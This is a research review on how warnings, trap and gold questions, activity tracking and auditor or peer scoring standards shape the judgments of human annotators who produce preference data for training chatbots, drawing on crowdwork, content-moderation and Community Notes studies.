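The same thing could happen in preference data. Suppose a warning makes some annotators choose the more cautious of two medical answers to look responsible, while others start reading carefully and find that the bolder answer is right. The overall split might not change. A developer could detect the effect only by comparing groups of annotators, which requires a record of who they were. Preference annotators don't usually report on their own conduct, so the pressure to look good may be weaker than in a survey about voting. But on politics, drugs or religion, annotators may feel that their choice of answer reflects on them.

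Of the four messages, the promise of a comparison is the easiest to rule out, because it did not measurably improve attention and had some of the strongest effects on false reports. Developers do something similar when they show annotators how their choices compare with everyone else's.

### Trap questions as a form of announcement

Anyone who spots a trap question learns that somebody is checking, although developers usually think of the question as a measurement. Hauser and Schwarz (2015), in *It's a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on "Tricky" Tasks*, tested whether this changes what people do next. In two online studies, participants answered a trap question either before or after a reasoning task.

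One task was the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of math problems with tempting wrong answers. Participants did better on this test, and on a task about probabilities, when the trap question came first. Hauser and Schwarz concluded that trap questions change attention as well as measuring it.

A year later, Hauser and colleagues looked for the same effect on ordinary survey questions and found almost none. They gave Mechanical Turk workers a trap question at the beginning or end of two surveys, one with 798 people and the other with 396, and analyzed only the people who passed it, about 93%.

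The surveys contained questions on which people are known to take shortcuts. One asked whether the government should ensure that everyone has adequate housing or each person should provide for themselves. With the trap at the end, 49% chose the government when that option came first and 36% when it came second. Putting the trap at the beginning didn't reliably shrink this difference. People also gave many "don't know" answers when the survey offered that option, whether or not they had already seen a trap. Only one of the twelve response patterns the researchers examined depended on the trap's position, and that one could easily be a fluke.

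The housing result is the most relevant to preference data, where an annotator may favor whichever answer appears first. If trap questions don't correct that habit in surveys, a developer shouldn't rely on them to correct it in comparisons of chatbot answers. Randomizing the order of the answers is safer, because neither answer then benefits on average, even if annotators keep the habit.

Kung, Kwok and Brown (2018), in *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?*, tested whether attention checks change how people rate themselves. Across two studies, 816 full-time workers rated 24 statements about their conduct at work, such as whether they help colleagues who have been absent. In one study, the researchers hid two instructions to select a particular number among the statements. The average rating was 5.64 on a seven-point scale with these instructions and 5.54 without them.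 In the other, some people first answered a longer attention check, and the average was 5.33 with the check and 5.29 without it. Neither difference was significant, and people in both groups seemed to interpret the statements in much the same way.

Kung and colleagues suggest that the statements may have been too simple for extra thought to matter, and that traps could have more effect on complex or ambiguous questions. Many preference pairs are both complex and ambiguous. Together, the experiments suggest that a trap makes people look for a catch, which helps when there is one, as in the widget problem or a fluent answer with a wrong date. It seems to have little effect on opinions, or on habits that people don't notice in themselves.

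Watching for trap questions might also change which qualities an annotator cares about. Someone who has just seen one may be more likely to notice the inaccuracy in summary A of the wedding post, and may also penalize A for it more than the instructions intended. Nobody seems to have tested this. Hauser and colleagues make the related point that traps suit researchers who want the most careful answers but may mislead those who want to know what people think spontaneously. A developer who wants to predict how ordinary users will react to a chatbot is closer to the second group.

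### Asking annotators not to use chatbots

An annotator can paste both answers into a chatbot, ask which is better and report the reply as her own opinion. Developers may forbid this and say they are checking for it. The best test of such a request is a writing task in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023).

In July 2023, researchers asked workers on Prolific, a platform that supplies research participants, to summarize medical abstracts in at least 100 words. They trained a classifier to estimate how many summaries came from a chatbot. In a first study of 168 workers, they gave no instructions about chatbots but said they would "manually inspect" some of the summaries. The estimated share was still about a third, so a general promise to look at the work evidently didn't deter everyone. An earlier study by three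 of the same researchers, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), had estimated 33% to 46% on Mechanical Turk.

For the main experiment, the researchers divided 720 workers among nine groups. Some workers again read only that the researchers expected high quality and would inspect some summaries. Others read an indirect request for human answers in their own words. The rest read that they must not use ChatGPT or other AI models and that the researchers would be monitoring for it. Each message went to three groups, one that could copy the abstract normally, one that saw it as an image and one that could not copy or paste at all. The table shows the estimated share of chatbot summaries.

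| What workers read | No obstacle | Text as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| General notice of inspection | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request and notice of monitoring | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Averaged over the three columns, the direct request lowered chatbot use by about six percentage points compared with the general notice. The indirect request lowered it by about two, which could be chance. Under the strictest combination, the direct request plus an obstacle, participants still used chatbots for about 16% of summaries. The experiment can't separate the effect of the request from that of the monitoring, because nobody read one without the other.

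The direct request lowered admitted AI use much more than estimated use, at least where there was no obstacle. In the follow-up survey, 15.8% of workers who had read the general notice said they had used AI, compared with 3.0% of those who had read the direct request. The classifier's estimates for the same groups were 27.6% and 24.0%. Many workers apparently didn't want to risk admitting it, even though the researchers had promised that an admission would not affect payment. Each group had only about 80 people, and the pattern was not consistent where there were obstacles. Even so, a developer who forbids chatbots and then asks annotators whether they obeyed will learn very little from the answers.

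The direct request may also have made human work worse. Among the summaries the classifier judged to be human, those written after the request kept fewer of the keywords that carried essential information, a drop of 6.2% that was unlikely to be chance. Workers who knew of the ban may have put less effort into a tedious task. But the experimenters had also replaced the sentence about high quality and inspection with one about AI, so workers may have thought the researchers cared about chatbots and not about keywords. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the request for quality when it adds the ban.

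These figures are more than three years old, and the researchers expected them to change as chatbots spread. Choosing between two answers is also less work than writing a 100-word summary, so the temptation may be weaker, but it leaves no text for a classifier to check for cheating. The possible harm is easier to estimate. Suppose 60% of annotators would choose A on their own, but 24% of all annotators hand the task to a chatbot that always picks A. The observed share for A becomes 69.6%, and the reward gap roughly doubles, from 0.405 to 0.828. At 15.8% chatbot use, the share is 66.3% and the gap is still 0.678. An agreement check would make these data look good, because annotators who consult the same chatbot tend to agree.

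### Telling annotators that they are training an AI

Developers who never mention checks still usually tell annotators that their choices will train an AI system, and knowing this can also change those choices. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested this effect with the ultimatum game in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*. In the game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing.

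Participants responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, in which their own share ranged from $1 to $6. They thought half came from other people and half from an AI. The researchers told some participants that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told the control group nothing about training. Those who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less. Rejecting these offers cost them 15 cents at most, because the bonus was 5% of their share in one randomly chosen round.

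People might have done this to get better offers from the AI later. A second experiment tested this by telling one group that only other people would face the AI they were training. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the group that expected to face the AI themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than the control group. Participants seem to have answered partly to teach the AI what they wanted it to learn, rather than to earn the most money.

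Some of the effect could come from feeling watched rather than from knowing that the AI was being trained. On every round, participants in the training groups saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the AI was learning from the offer, while the control group saw neither. Clifford and Jerit cite research suggesting that even a picture of eyes can make people worry about their reputation. To separate the two explanations, the experiment would have needed a group that saw the webcam without any mention of training.

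Treiman and colleagues (2024) found the same shift across five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. The shift lasted even after people who had trained an AI learned that their responses would no longer be used for training, and they kept rejecting unfair offers when they played again. In three more experiments, reported in a later paper, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), participants rejected unfair offers even though they could have increased their rewards by teaching an AI to accept them. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people rely more on intuition than on calculation when they train an AI.

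An annotator may enjoy a flattering answer and still think that a chatbot shouldn't flatter people. If she knows she is training the chatbot, she may record how she thinks it should behave instead of which answer she would rather receive. A developer might want either judgment, but it should tell annotators which one, because those who have to guess will not all guess the same way. Hiding the purpose of the work won't solve the problem, since people hired to compare chatbot answers will work it out.

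In experiments that alternate announced and unannounced blocks, the effect of an announcement may carry over into the next block. The ultimatum players did not return to their old behavior when their training role ended, although the students in Reid and DeMaster's study did so within a day of hearing about secret checks. A developer can look for carryover by comparing unannounced blocks from before the first announcement with those that follow one.

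### Software that watches people work

Recent reporting about AI data workers has focused on software that records their activity. Brad Salomons joined an AI training platform in late 2025, mostly to match images and describe them, and had to install a program that tracked his working time and scored his productivity. Salomons (2026) writes in the blog post *digital boss* that the score depended on mouse movement. Anyone who fell below 65% risked being put on a list with restricted access to work.

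People sit still when they read or watch video. Salomons got into the habit of moving the mouse while reading, and eventually stopped taking tasks that involved long texts or video clips, regardless of how well he could have done them. This is one person's account of one platform, but an incentive to avoid long texts would be bad for preference annotation, where annotators read two answers that may each run to several pages.

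The account shows how tracking changed the way one person worked and which tasks he accepted. It contains no evidence that he judged anything differently. If other workers made the same choice, there would still be a selection effect, because the longest answers would go to people who didn't mind a low score or had found a way around it. Those people might be more patient, or they might skim while jiggling the mouse. A developer could find out which by giving all the workers the same hidden test pairs.

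The 凤凰网 feature also doesn't compare monitored work with unmonitored work. The freelance writer in the feature later got a second job from Mercor, rating how well a chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone suited the user, which is close to preference annotation. The offer came on a Sunday, the induction meeting was 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep. Most of the workers in the feature asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. These details show pressure and insecurity. It is reasonable to suspect that a tired, anxious person rates answers differently, though the feature doesn't compare her ratings with a rested person's.

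The complaints against Scale AI over its Outlier platform concern privacy law. According to Popular AI, freelancers may have to accept identity checks and screen monitoring, as well as activity tracking, to get paid work. Regulators will have to decide whether the company had lawful grounds to collect so much information. Their decision won't settle whether the labels are good, because tracking, lawful or not, could make people read more carefully or shift their attention to moving the mouse.

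### Writing the notice

A developer who needs a notice can start from the audit message, which had the best record of improving attention, and limit it to what the tests measure. For a project that collects opinions, the notice might read: "Some pairs are tests, in which one answer clearly ignores the user's request. On all other pairs, we want your own view, and we aren't hoping for a particular answer." Annotators then know that they can be penalized for careless reading but not for an unusual opinion. This wording is a guess from indirect evidence, so a developer should try it on some annotators before giving it to all.

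If the developer tells annotators that only the test pairs are scored, that has to be true. If it also scores them by how often they agree with the majority, they will find out when the first of them loses work over an opinion, and they won't believe the next notice. Disclosing the majority scoring would be honest, but it would bring back the incentive to guess what others think. The developer can avoid both problems by scoring only the test pairs.

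A project like InstructGPT's, in which annotators apply written criteria, needs a different notice. The developer can tell annotators that reviewers will compare their choices with the guidelines, and name the criteria reviewers will check. It still helps to ask annotators to flag pairs for which the guidelines give no clear answer. Otherwise, annotators who are unsure have to guess what the reviewer would prefer, and the developer can't tell those guesses from judgments.

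Annotators should also know what happens after a failed test, such as a retry, a conversation or the loss of the project. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, covers both unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work among data workers in the United States. An annotator who doesn't know the rule may assume she can lose the job over any disagreement, and so may side with the presumed majority even when the developer never asked her to. Stating the rule takes almost no effort. A rule under which one missed test has no consequence also protects careful people from losing work over a badly written test.

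## Choosing the check questions

A developer who promises to score annotators only on test pairs has to choose pairs that have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. Careful annotators will lose their bonus if the answers are debatable, and if they can recognize the test pairs, the scores will show only how they behave when tested.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* requires gold questions in preference data to have a nearly certain correct answer and to look like ordinary work. Its example of an uncertain pair is two answers to "What is the history of the bed?" that both trace beds from simple platforms in the ancient world to modern adjustable ones. If people split evenly over which is better, an annotator who reads both answers and one who flips a coin will each match the official answer half the time.

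Gold questions need to resemble ordinary ones because the paper's theory of bonuses assumes that annotators take equal care over both. Annotators who can tell them apart may not do so. However, Checco, Bates and Demartini found in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that crowdworkers who were shown which questions were probably checks spent longer on those but did not neglect the others.

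### Letting a reward model find clear pairs

Experts can't read through a hundred thousand pairs to find the clear ones, so the paper proposes using an existing reward model. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the model's scores for a pair into a predicted probability p that people prefer answer A. The certainty of the pair is

c = 2 × |p − 0.5|

which is 0 if the model predicts an even split and 1 if it predicts that everyone will choose the same answer. The developer ranks all the pairs by c and takes as many as it needs from the top. If the model predicted a 60–40 split on the wedding summaries, their certainty would be only 0.2. The researchers' own gold questions had predicted probabilities above 99.99%, which corresponds to a reward gap of more than 9.2.

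To test the rule, the researchers compared the predictions of a reward model called Skywork with the recorded choices in six preference datasets. In most of the datasets, the model matched more than 90% of the choices among the 10% of pairs with the most confident predictions. Two other reward models gave similar results.

These figures probably overstate how well the rule would work on ordinary human preferences. GPT-4 rated the answers in one dataset, UltraFeedback, so a match there means only that two AI systems agree. From another, PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers kept only pairs with one safe answer and one unsafe answer, which are easier to predict than most. The researchers suggest that human experts could remove doubtful questions from the model's selection. The experts should ideally judge each pair before seeing the model's choice, because they may conform to it too.

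### Realistic and instructed gold questions

The researchers then compared two kinds of gold question in an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific. Each annotator picked the safer answer in nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, where users ask for help with tasks such as smuggling weapons across a border. Two of the nine pairs were gold. Half of the annotators saw realistic gold questions, as the selection rule had found them. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added line identifying the question as an attention check and giving the response to select. The researchers told everyone in the task description that they would get a bonus, worth half the base payment, only if they passed the attention check.

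The researchers measured accuracy on the other seven pairs by counting how often annotators chose the answer that the original dataset preferred.

| Gold questions | Accuracy of annotators who passed both | Accuracy of annotators who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

In this sample, realistic questions separated careful annotators from careless ones better than instructed questions did. But the two gaps differ by only 4.1 points, or about 0.3 of a pair per person. Even if half of each group had failed, which would make the comparison about as precise as possible, the margin of error on that difference would exceed ten points.

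One of the instructed questions was also confusing. In it, a user asks how to make an ex feel bad through social media, and an added line tells annotators to select the answer that explains how to do it. An annotator who mistook that line for part of the user's message, and followed the general instructions to pick the safer answer, would have failed the check.

The experiment tested whether gold questions can detect careless annotators, not whether they make anyone more careful. Because the researchers sorted people by whether they had passed, a gap between the two groups would appear even if the questions had no effect on anyone's judgments. The paper suggests that realistic questions influence annotators more, but a larger gap isn't evidence of that. All 90 annotators knew about the attention check, so there was no unchecked group to compare them with.

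A failed question is also weak evidence about any one person. The annotators who failed still chose the expected answer in more than 80% of the other pairs. Someone who has a 95% chance of answering each gold question correctly will miss at least one of two about 10% of the time.

The seven ordinary pairs were also unusually clear. The researchers used only pairs for which a reward model gave the dataset's preferred answer a probability above 90%. This let them measure accuracy, but the experiment therefore can't show whether people who pass gold questions also judge contested pairs carefully.

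### What easy questions miss

Contested pairs make up a large part of preference work. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that annotators were divided on 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as divided only if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Most disagreements came from differences in taste or vague requests, not mistakes. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer discussed the factors to consider in 356 words, and another said in 53 words that it depends on the person.

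No gold question can show who is right about the necklace answers. An annotator could pass every gold question and still always choose the longer answer in pairs like this one. The developer would have good evidence that she can spot a dangerous or irrelevant answer, but very little about how she handles the pairs where her judgment matters most.

Easy questions can still affect the results on contested pairs, because developers use them to decide which annotators to keep. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 annotators who had failed multiple quality or performance checks. Removing that many people can have a selection effect, as it did when Ghafouri and colleagues left out inconsistent raters. The effect may be smaller when developers remove people for answering gold questions incorrectly. A developer can check for it by keeping the removed annotators'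 labels and comparing the votes on contested pairs with and without them.

Another problem with using a reward model to choose gold questions is that the model can be confident about pairs on which people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* tested the same Skywork model on MultiPref. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the model gave its favored answer an average probability of 76%, compared with 84% on pairs where annotators clearly agreed. The reward models in the study were also about as decisive on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs where they agreed. The selection rule is safer than these averages suggest, since it uses only the most extreme predictions, but it could still select some contested pairs.

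Reward models can also be confident for bad reasons. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), superficial features of answers, such as verbosity, had an average correlation of +0.36 with reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists other known biases, including a preference for answers that flatter the user's opinion and sensitivity to redundant whitespace. If a bias like this explains the model's confidence, annotators who share the bias will pass the gold question.

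Suppose the model supplies the answers to 100 gold questions and gets eight wrong. An annotator who judges every pair correctly scores 92, while one who makes the same eight mistakes as the model scores 100. If the bonus requires a score of 95, the developer pays only the second annotator. If it then trains its next reward model only on labels from people who passed, the new model may learn the old one's bias. The developer could mistake this for success because the annotators and the model would agree so often.

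Expert screening can remove bad questions but can't recover good ones that the model ranked too low. For example, a reward model that fails to detect a wrong date in a fluent answer is unlikely to rank that pair near the top. The developer can look for such questions among pairs that several people have already judged, and pick those where they agree but the model is unsure or wrong. Experts should check these too, since annotators can all miss the same error.

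### How the mix of correct answers changes judgments

Gold questions can also teach annotators which answers to expect, especially when the developer shows them the correct answer afterwards. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) studied this with Mechanical Turk workers who judged whether products matched a shopper's search. An iPhone case, for example, does not match a search for "iphone". The correct label was "Not Matching" for about 83% of the products in the test set. Workers trained on gold questions, then got more of them during the job, with an explanation after each mistake. The researchers ran five versions of the task, in which "Not Matching" was the correct answer to between 8% and 84% of the gold questions.

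Workers' average accuracy rose from 69% to 79% as the share of "Not Matching" gold increased towards its share in the real work. This seems to favor matching the two, though some of the gain may have come from workers choosing the common answer more often, since answering "Not Matching" every time would have scored 83%. Majority votes were most accurate with the most even mix of gold, at 87.7%, compared with 85% when the gold matched the real work, possibly because a vote can't cancel out errors that most workers share. The difference could also be chance, since only 25 workers passed the training in one version and 17 in the other.

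Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, provide stronger evidence from a field experiment with 290 people. The participants looked for cancerous cells called blasts on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for prizes by labeling medical images. A third of the images were gold, and the app showed the correct answer after each one. Blasts made up 20% of the ordinary images for everyone, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to see gold images with either 20% or 50% blasts.

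When blasts made up 20% of the gold questions, participants missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts in the ordinary images and mistook 10–15% of the other cells for blasts. When blasts made up 50%, participants missed fewer blasts but mistook more of the other cells for them, although blasts were equally common in the ordinary images both times. Image classifiers trained on the two sets of labels differed in the same way, so the choice of gold questions affected the finished models as well as people's judgments on other items.

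In other experiments, people broadened a category as examples of it became rarer. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people a thousand dots on a scale from purple to blue. When blue dots became less common, people began to call some purple dots blue. They did so even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, or paid them to keep their standard constant. In a task closer to annotation, participants judged 240 research proposals as if they sat on an ethics board. Once unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

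Feedback appears to explain why the results are opposite. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot task on Mechanical Turk and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. People became less willing to call a borderline dot blue when they were told after each dot whether they were right, and the same people became more willing when they got no feedback. The researchers suggest that feedback makes people notice their false alarms, which become a larger share of their mistakes when blue dots are rare. Without feedback, people may notice only that they seldom answer "blue" and start to give that answer more often.

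Feedback has had a similar effect in other visual tasks. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage scans. People were more reluctant to report rare targets, and feedback after every item was associated with greater reluctance. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the combined estimate may be too high. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes the same reluctance with feedback when people looked for rare blast cells.

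Feedback on some questions can also change how people judge later ones. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, analyzed data from 803 DiagnosUs users who judged skin images in blocks of 80. After a block with feedback, people were more reluctant to report melanoma in the next block if 20% of the images had shown it, and more willing if 50% had. The effect showed no sign of fading, though some people waited a day or more between blocks. Blocks without feedback had no significant effect on the next one.

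### Balancing gold questions for preference data

These results apply most directly when annotators label single answers as harmful or harmless and few answers are harmful. If harmful answers are equally rare in the check questions and annotators see the correct label after each one, they may start to overlook harm in borderline cases. If they get no feedback, they may instead start to label harmless answers as harmful.

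When annotators compare two answers, the developer can easily make the left and right answers correct equally often, but other features are harder to balance. If the longer answer is correct in 80% of the gold questions and annotators see their results, they may learn to prefer longer answers in ordinary pairs too. Nobody seems to have tested this on preference annotators. Selecting gold questions with a reward model that favors long answers would make such an imbalance more likely. Before using a set of gold questions, a developer should count how often the correct answer is the longer one, the one with more formatting or the one that refuses the request.

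Epping and colleagues recommend separate sets of gold questions for measuring and for teaching. The measuring set should have the same mix of answers as the real work, while the developer can choose the mix in the teaching set to correct a known bias. For preference data, it makes sense to give feedback only on the teaching set, so that annotators learn as little as possible from the measuring set.

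A balanced set can also measure accuracy on unbalanced work, provided that the developer scores each type of question separately. Suppose an annotator is right on 95% of gold pairs in which the longer answer is better and on 70% of those in which the shorter one is better. On a balanced set, she scores 82.5%. If the longer answer is better in 80% of the ordinary clear pairs, her expected accuracy on them is

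0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

The separate scores show that she misses three in ten of the pairs in which the shorter answer is better, which can't be seen from either total. A trainer could then go through some of those pairs with her.

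## Choosing the standard that raters are scored against

Gold questions score annotators only on pairs that have a clear answer. To score them on other pairs, a developer has to use somebody's opinion as the standard, usually that of a supervisor or of most other annotators. Annotators who want a good score then have a reason to guess that opinion.

Social media companies have dealt with this problem for years because they score the people who decide which posts break the rules, but their experience bears only indirectly on RLHF. Paid content moderators apply a written policy, as InstructGPT's annotators applied written criteria, but they judge posts one at a time and can lose their jobs over a slightly lower score. Contributors to X's Community Notes are volunteers who rate notes other users have written about disputed posts.

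### Auditors as the standard

Companies commonly send a sample of moderators' finished decisions to another reviewer. They can also put old posts with known answers back into the ordinary queue. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from a professional association for trust and safety workers, describes both methods. Recycled posts work much like gold questions, so they have to look like new posts, which is hard when a post warns of a danger that has since passed.

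Facebook relied on repeat reviews. Its *Hard Questions* (2018) says that ideally, two people who review the same post would always make the same decision. The company audited a sample of decisions every week and also audited the auditors.

*The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019) describes how Facebook moderators were audited in Phoenix, where the contractor Cognizant employed about 1,000 of them. One moderator, whom Newton calls Miguel, made around 1,500 decisions a week. Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of these, and a Cognizant quality assurance worker, who earned a dollar an hour more than Miguel, reviewed them. Facebook employees then audited some of the reviews. If Miguel removed the right post but gave the wrong reason, he still lost a point.

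Facebook called the resulting score "accuracy" and set a target of 95%, but the site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s. "Accuracy is only judged by agreement," Miguel told Newton. If he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, that decision would count as correct.

Simple arithmetic shows why the target was so hard to reach. Suppose a moderator and an auditor each apply the policy correctly to 95% of posts, choose only between keeping and removing, and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on

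0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%

of posts. To agree on 95%, each would have to be right about 97.4% of the time. Moderators in Tampa had a target of 98%, which many of them missed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019). That would require both people to be right 99% of the time. The easier way to reach such a target is for moderators and auditors to make the same mistakes.

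Because the sample is small, a moderator's score also depends on luck. If auditors would agree with 97% of all her decisions and they check 55 a week, her score will still fall below 95% in about 23% of weeks.

A moderator who thought an auditor was wrong could appeal, which people at the site called getting the point back. Cognizant later required moderators to get a more experienced colleague's approval before appealing. Appeals can correct an auditor who marks a good decision as an error, but moderators have no reason to appeal when the auditor shares their mistake, as in Miguel's heroin example. Users can also appeal, but according to TSPA's guide, their appeals mainly reveal posts that moderators wrongly removed.

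Moderators can also put pressure on the auditor. A former quality assurance worker, whom Newton calls Randy, said that moderators had confronted him in the parking lot five or six times in a year to make him change a ruling. He began bringing a gun to work. If an auditor gives in to such threats, agreement rises even though the moderators' decisions are no better.

Even conscientious moderators could not always tell which rule an auditor would apply, so guessing what the auditor believed the policy to be was a sensible way to keep their jobs. Managers posted new guidance almost daily, and the software did not show it in order. Six current and former employees told Newton that they had made mistakes because an outdated post appeared at the top of their feed. After the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, managers told moderators to remove a video and, a few hours later, to leave it up. The policy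 did not cover images of choking, so a team leader made up a rule that allowed them unless the fingers pressed into the skin.

### What moderators' testimony can establish

Newton's interviews with a dozen current and former employees are good evidence of how the audits worked, and Facebook's own account confirms the weekly samples. The interviews are weaker evidence of what most moderators experienced, because people who seek out a reporter may be unusually unhappy. A Facebook spokeswoman told Newton that the stories didn't reflect the daily experience of most contractors. Five volunteers whom he met on a visit said they felt safe and supported, but their boss was sitting beside them, which may have made them unusually careful.

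The interviews show that moderators had a reason to predict the auditor's decision, but not how often they did. Miguel complained about how Facebook calculated the score, but he didn't say he changed his decisions to improve it. Newton describes him as applying the policy diligently even when it made no sense to him.

If a moderator said she predicts the auditor's decisions, we would know that this happens, but not how much it affects her judgments. When a video clearly shows a murder, the policy and the auditor both require its removal, so predicting the auditor doesn't change her decision. It matters only for posts she would otherwise have judged differently, and she may not know which those are.

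A moderator who decides by predicting the auditor can still make the right decision. Facebook wanted its policy applied, and the auditor may know the policy better than the moderator does. Predicting the auditor causes harm when the auditor is mistaken, which is common enough that *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023) treats human error as inherent in many audits.

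In a 1970s experiment, observers shifted their judgments towards those of whichever assessor they expected. A company could measure this effect in its own raters by adapting the experiment to use borderline posts on which its auditors disagree.

### When people know what the checker thinks

Psychologists have studied why people respond this way in research on accountability, the expectation of having to justify a judgment to someone. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when this expectation reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. The effect depends largely on whether people know the views of the person they must answer to.

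According to Tetlock's theory, people prefer to make up their minds with little effort. If they know what their audience thinks, the easiest course is to adopt that position. If they don't, they have to imagine what objections a critic might raise, which leads them to consider more sides of the question. Once they have committed to a position, however, they mostly look for reasons they were right.

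In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested this with 325 people, who gave their views on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear weapons freeze and the death penalty. The researchers promised some participants that nobody could trace their answers to them, and told others that they would have to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some in this second group learned nothing about their partner, while others learned that the partner was consistently liberal or consistently conservative.

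Participants wrote their thoughts for five minutes per issue, either before or after stating their position. The researchers scored these notes for complexity. Someone who wrote only that the death penalty is barbaric got the lowest score. Someone who weighed the disgust that some crimes provoke against the risk of executing an innocent person scored higher, and someone who also explained how the two considerations fit together scored higher still.

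The results supported the theory. People who knew their partner's politics shifted their stated positions towards the partner's. People who didn't know, and who wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, thought in more complex ways. Those who had already taken a position wrote more one-sided notes, mostly defending it.

Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's work, describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. People who expected to answer to someone they knew was liberal or conservative moved towards that person's views, but their thinking didn't become more complex. Those who didn't know the person's views thought in more complex ways and didn't shift their position. In another of Tetlock's studies, about a murder trial, people handled the evidence better only if they knew before seeing it that they would be held accountable.

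This suggests that developers should tell annotators about an audit before they read the answers, but not tell them which answers the reviewer tends to like. However, the evidence comes from people who expected to discuss politics, not to be scored. Annotators whose pay depends on their score have more reason to conform than those participants did.

Hiding the reviewer's views also becomes harder over time. If the same reviewer marks an annotator's choices every week and she sees the results, she'll learn the reviewer's taste. Rotating reviewers would slow this down, but she could still play safe by choosing "slightly better" every time. Tetlock and colleagues mentioned playing safe as another way to cope with an unknown audience, and their participants could do it by choosing positions near the middle of the scale.

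Professionals also seem susceptible to this pressure. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress what the people they answered to would accept instead of the most accurate information. Tetlock told The Atlantic that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment, and that only carefully designed ones make people more self-critical.

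### Other raters as the standard

Scoring raters against each other avoids the cost of auditors and the influence of any one auditor's taste. But it also gives raters a reason to guess what most others will choose, as the penalty for disagreement did in the crowdwork experiment by Shaw and colleagues. Community Notes provides the largest body of data on people working under such a rule for months.

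Community Notes, called Birdwatch until November 2022, lets users of X (then Twitter) write notes that add context to misleading posts. Others rate each note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The platform doesn't take a simple average. It models each rating as

rating = μ + h + i + f × g

Here μ is the general level of ratings, h is how generous the rater is, and i is how helpful people of all viewpoints find the note. The rater's viewpoint is f and the note's is g, so f × g is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. For a note with i = 0.4, a rater with h = 0.1, and μ = 0.2, the model predicts a rating of 0.9 if f × g is 0.2 and a rating of 0.5 if f × g is −0.2.

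The platform shows a note to everyone if i is at least 0.4. A note that only one side likes has a large g but a small i, so it stays hidden. This makes the standard better than a plain majority vote, but it still comes from the same raters who are scored against it.

In September 2022, Twitter introduced a score called Rating Impact, which rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors started at zero and had to reach five before they could write notes, according to Twitter's *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process more visible notes* (2022).

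The platform also computes a rater helpfulness score, which decides whose ratings count in a second round of scoring. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, the formula is

(s − 10h) / t

In this formula, t is the number of eligible ratings, s is how many of them matched the note's final status, and h is how many times the rater called a note helpful that others strongly considered abusive. Raters need a score of at least 0.66. Someone who matched on 36 of 50 ratings scores 0.72, but a single rating counted in h would lower that to 0.52. Only ratings made before the outcome is known are eligible, so raters can gain by predicting the result but not by copying it.

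Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, looked for signs that raters changed their judgments. They ran the platform's published code on its public ratings and compared the months before and after October 1, 2022. They call raters "minority" if their estimated viewpoint, f, falls on the less common side.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters aligned with the minority | 41.6% | 36.2% |
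| Correlation between viewpoint alignment and ratings, 1,202 continuing users | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Posts on controversial topics whose first note became Helpful | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Posts on other topics whose first note became Helpful | 6.2% | 19.9% |

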